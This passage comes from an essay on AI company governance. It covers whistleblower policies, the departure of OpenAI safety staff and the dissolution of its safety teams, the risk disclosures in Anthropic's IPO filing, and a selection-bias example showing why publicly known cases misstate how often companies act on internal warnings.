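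One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. If he was right, bad news was being softened before it reached the public as well as before it reached the company's leaders.

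Anthropic's current policy grants much of what the letter asked for. Staff can report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and the company says it won't use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton have criticised Anthropic severely since leaving, so these rights seem to work in practice, at least for people who have left.

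A company's practices don't always match its written policies. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It found no whistleblowing policy at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Many of OpenAI's safety staff have left. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but dissolved the team the same month he resigned. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has since closed two more safety teams, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026. Axios reports in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that the company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety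 teams have also left.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's job was to turn test results into public statements, so he was well placed to see whether bad results went unreported. OpenAI could fairly cite its two-week pause as evidence that it slows down, though the pause began only after the breach.

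These departures are hard to interpret by themselves, because AI researchers change jobs often and some of these people may have left for money or a rest. A comparison of how long safety staff and other researchers stay at OpenAI would help. The closing of a safety team is also hard to interpret. Its members may now work alongside the people who build the models, where they may have more influence, or the company may no longer have anyone as independent as NASA's software testers.

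Companies also describe dangers to investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and American law requires a company in that position to disclose the risks that could matter to investors. Shareholders can sue if it leaves one out, so its lawyers have good reason to list remote dangers as well as likely ones. A warning about catastrophe in such a document is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried, and even weaker evidence of what they would do. The filing is more informative about who could overrule a warning. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, public shareholders will have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and its members may not directly own the company's stock, so they wouldn't personally profit from a risky release.

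### The warnings that nobody hears about

Suppose a company receives 100 serious internal warnings in a year. It acts on 80 and ignores 20, and five of the ignored warnings lead to public accidents. The company publicises only one of the 80 delays and repairs it makes. An outsider who collects cases will find six, and the company will have acted on the warning in one of them. It will therefore appear to act on 17% of warnings, although the true figure is 80%.

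The cautious decisions that become public are also unusual, because a company is more likely to announce that it held back a very powerful model than that it spent three weeks fixing an ordinary one. Fifteen of the ignored warnings came to nothing, and nobody counts those either, although ignoring some of them may have been a reckless decision that turned out well by luck.

The fairest way to judge these decisions is by what the company would have lost by waiting, since a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad. With the GPT-4o update and the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would probably have lost a few days. Even a company that cared only about its own reputation and expenses had reason to wait, so these two cases suggest that OpenAI's staff discounted the danger itself, whether from optimism, habit or a lack of authority to stop. A pause under Anthropic's old policy could have lasted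 much longer and let rivals overtake the company. Competition is therefore a believable reason for Anthropic's decision, and better testers or franker meetings would not have removed that pressure.

OpenAI's new alert system could produce much better evidence than any collection of scandals, because it should record every serious alert, including those that staff dismissed. An outside auditor could count how often staff paused work after an alert, and later check how many of the dismissed alerts were real.
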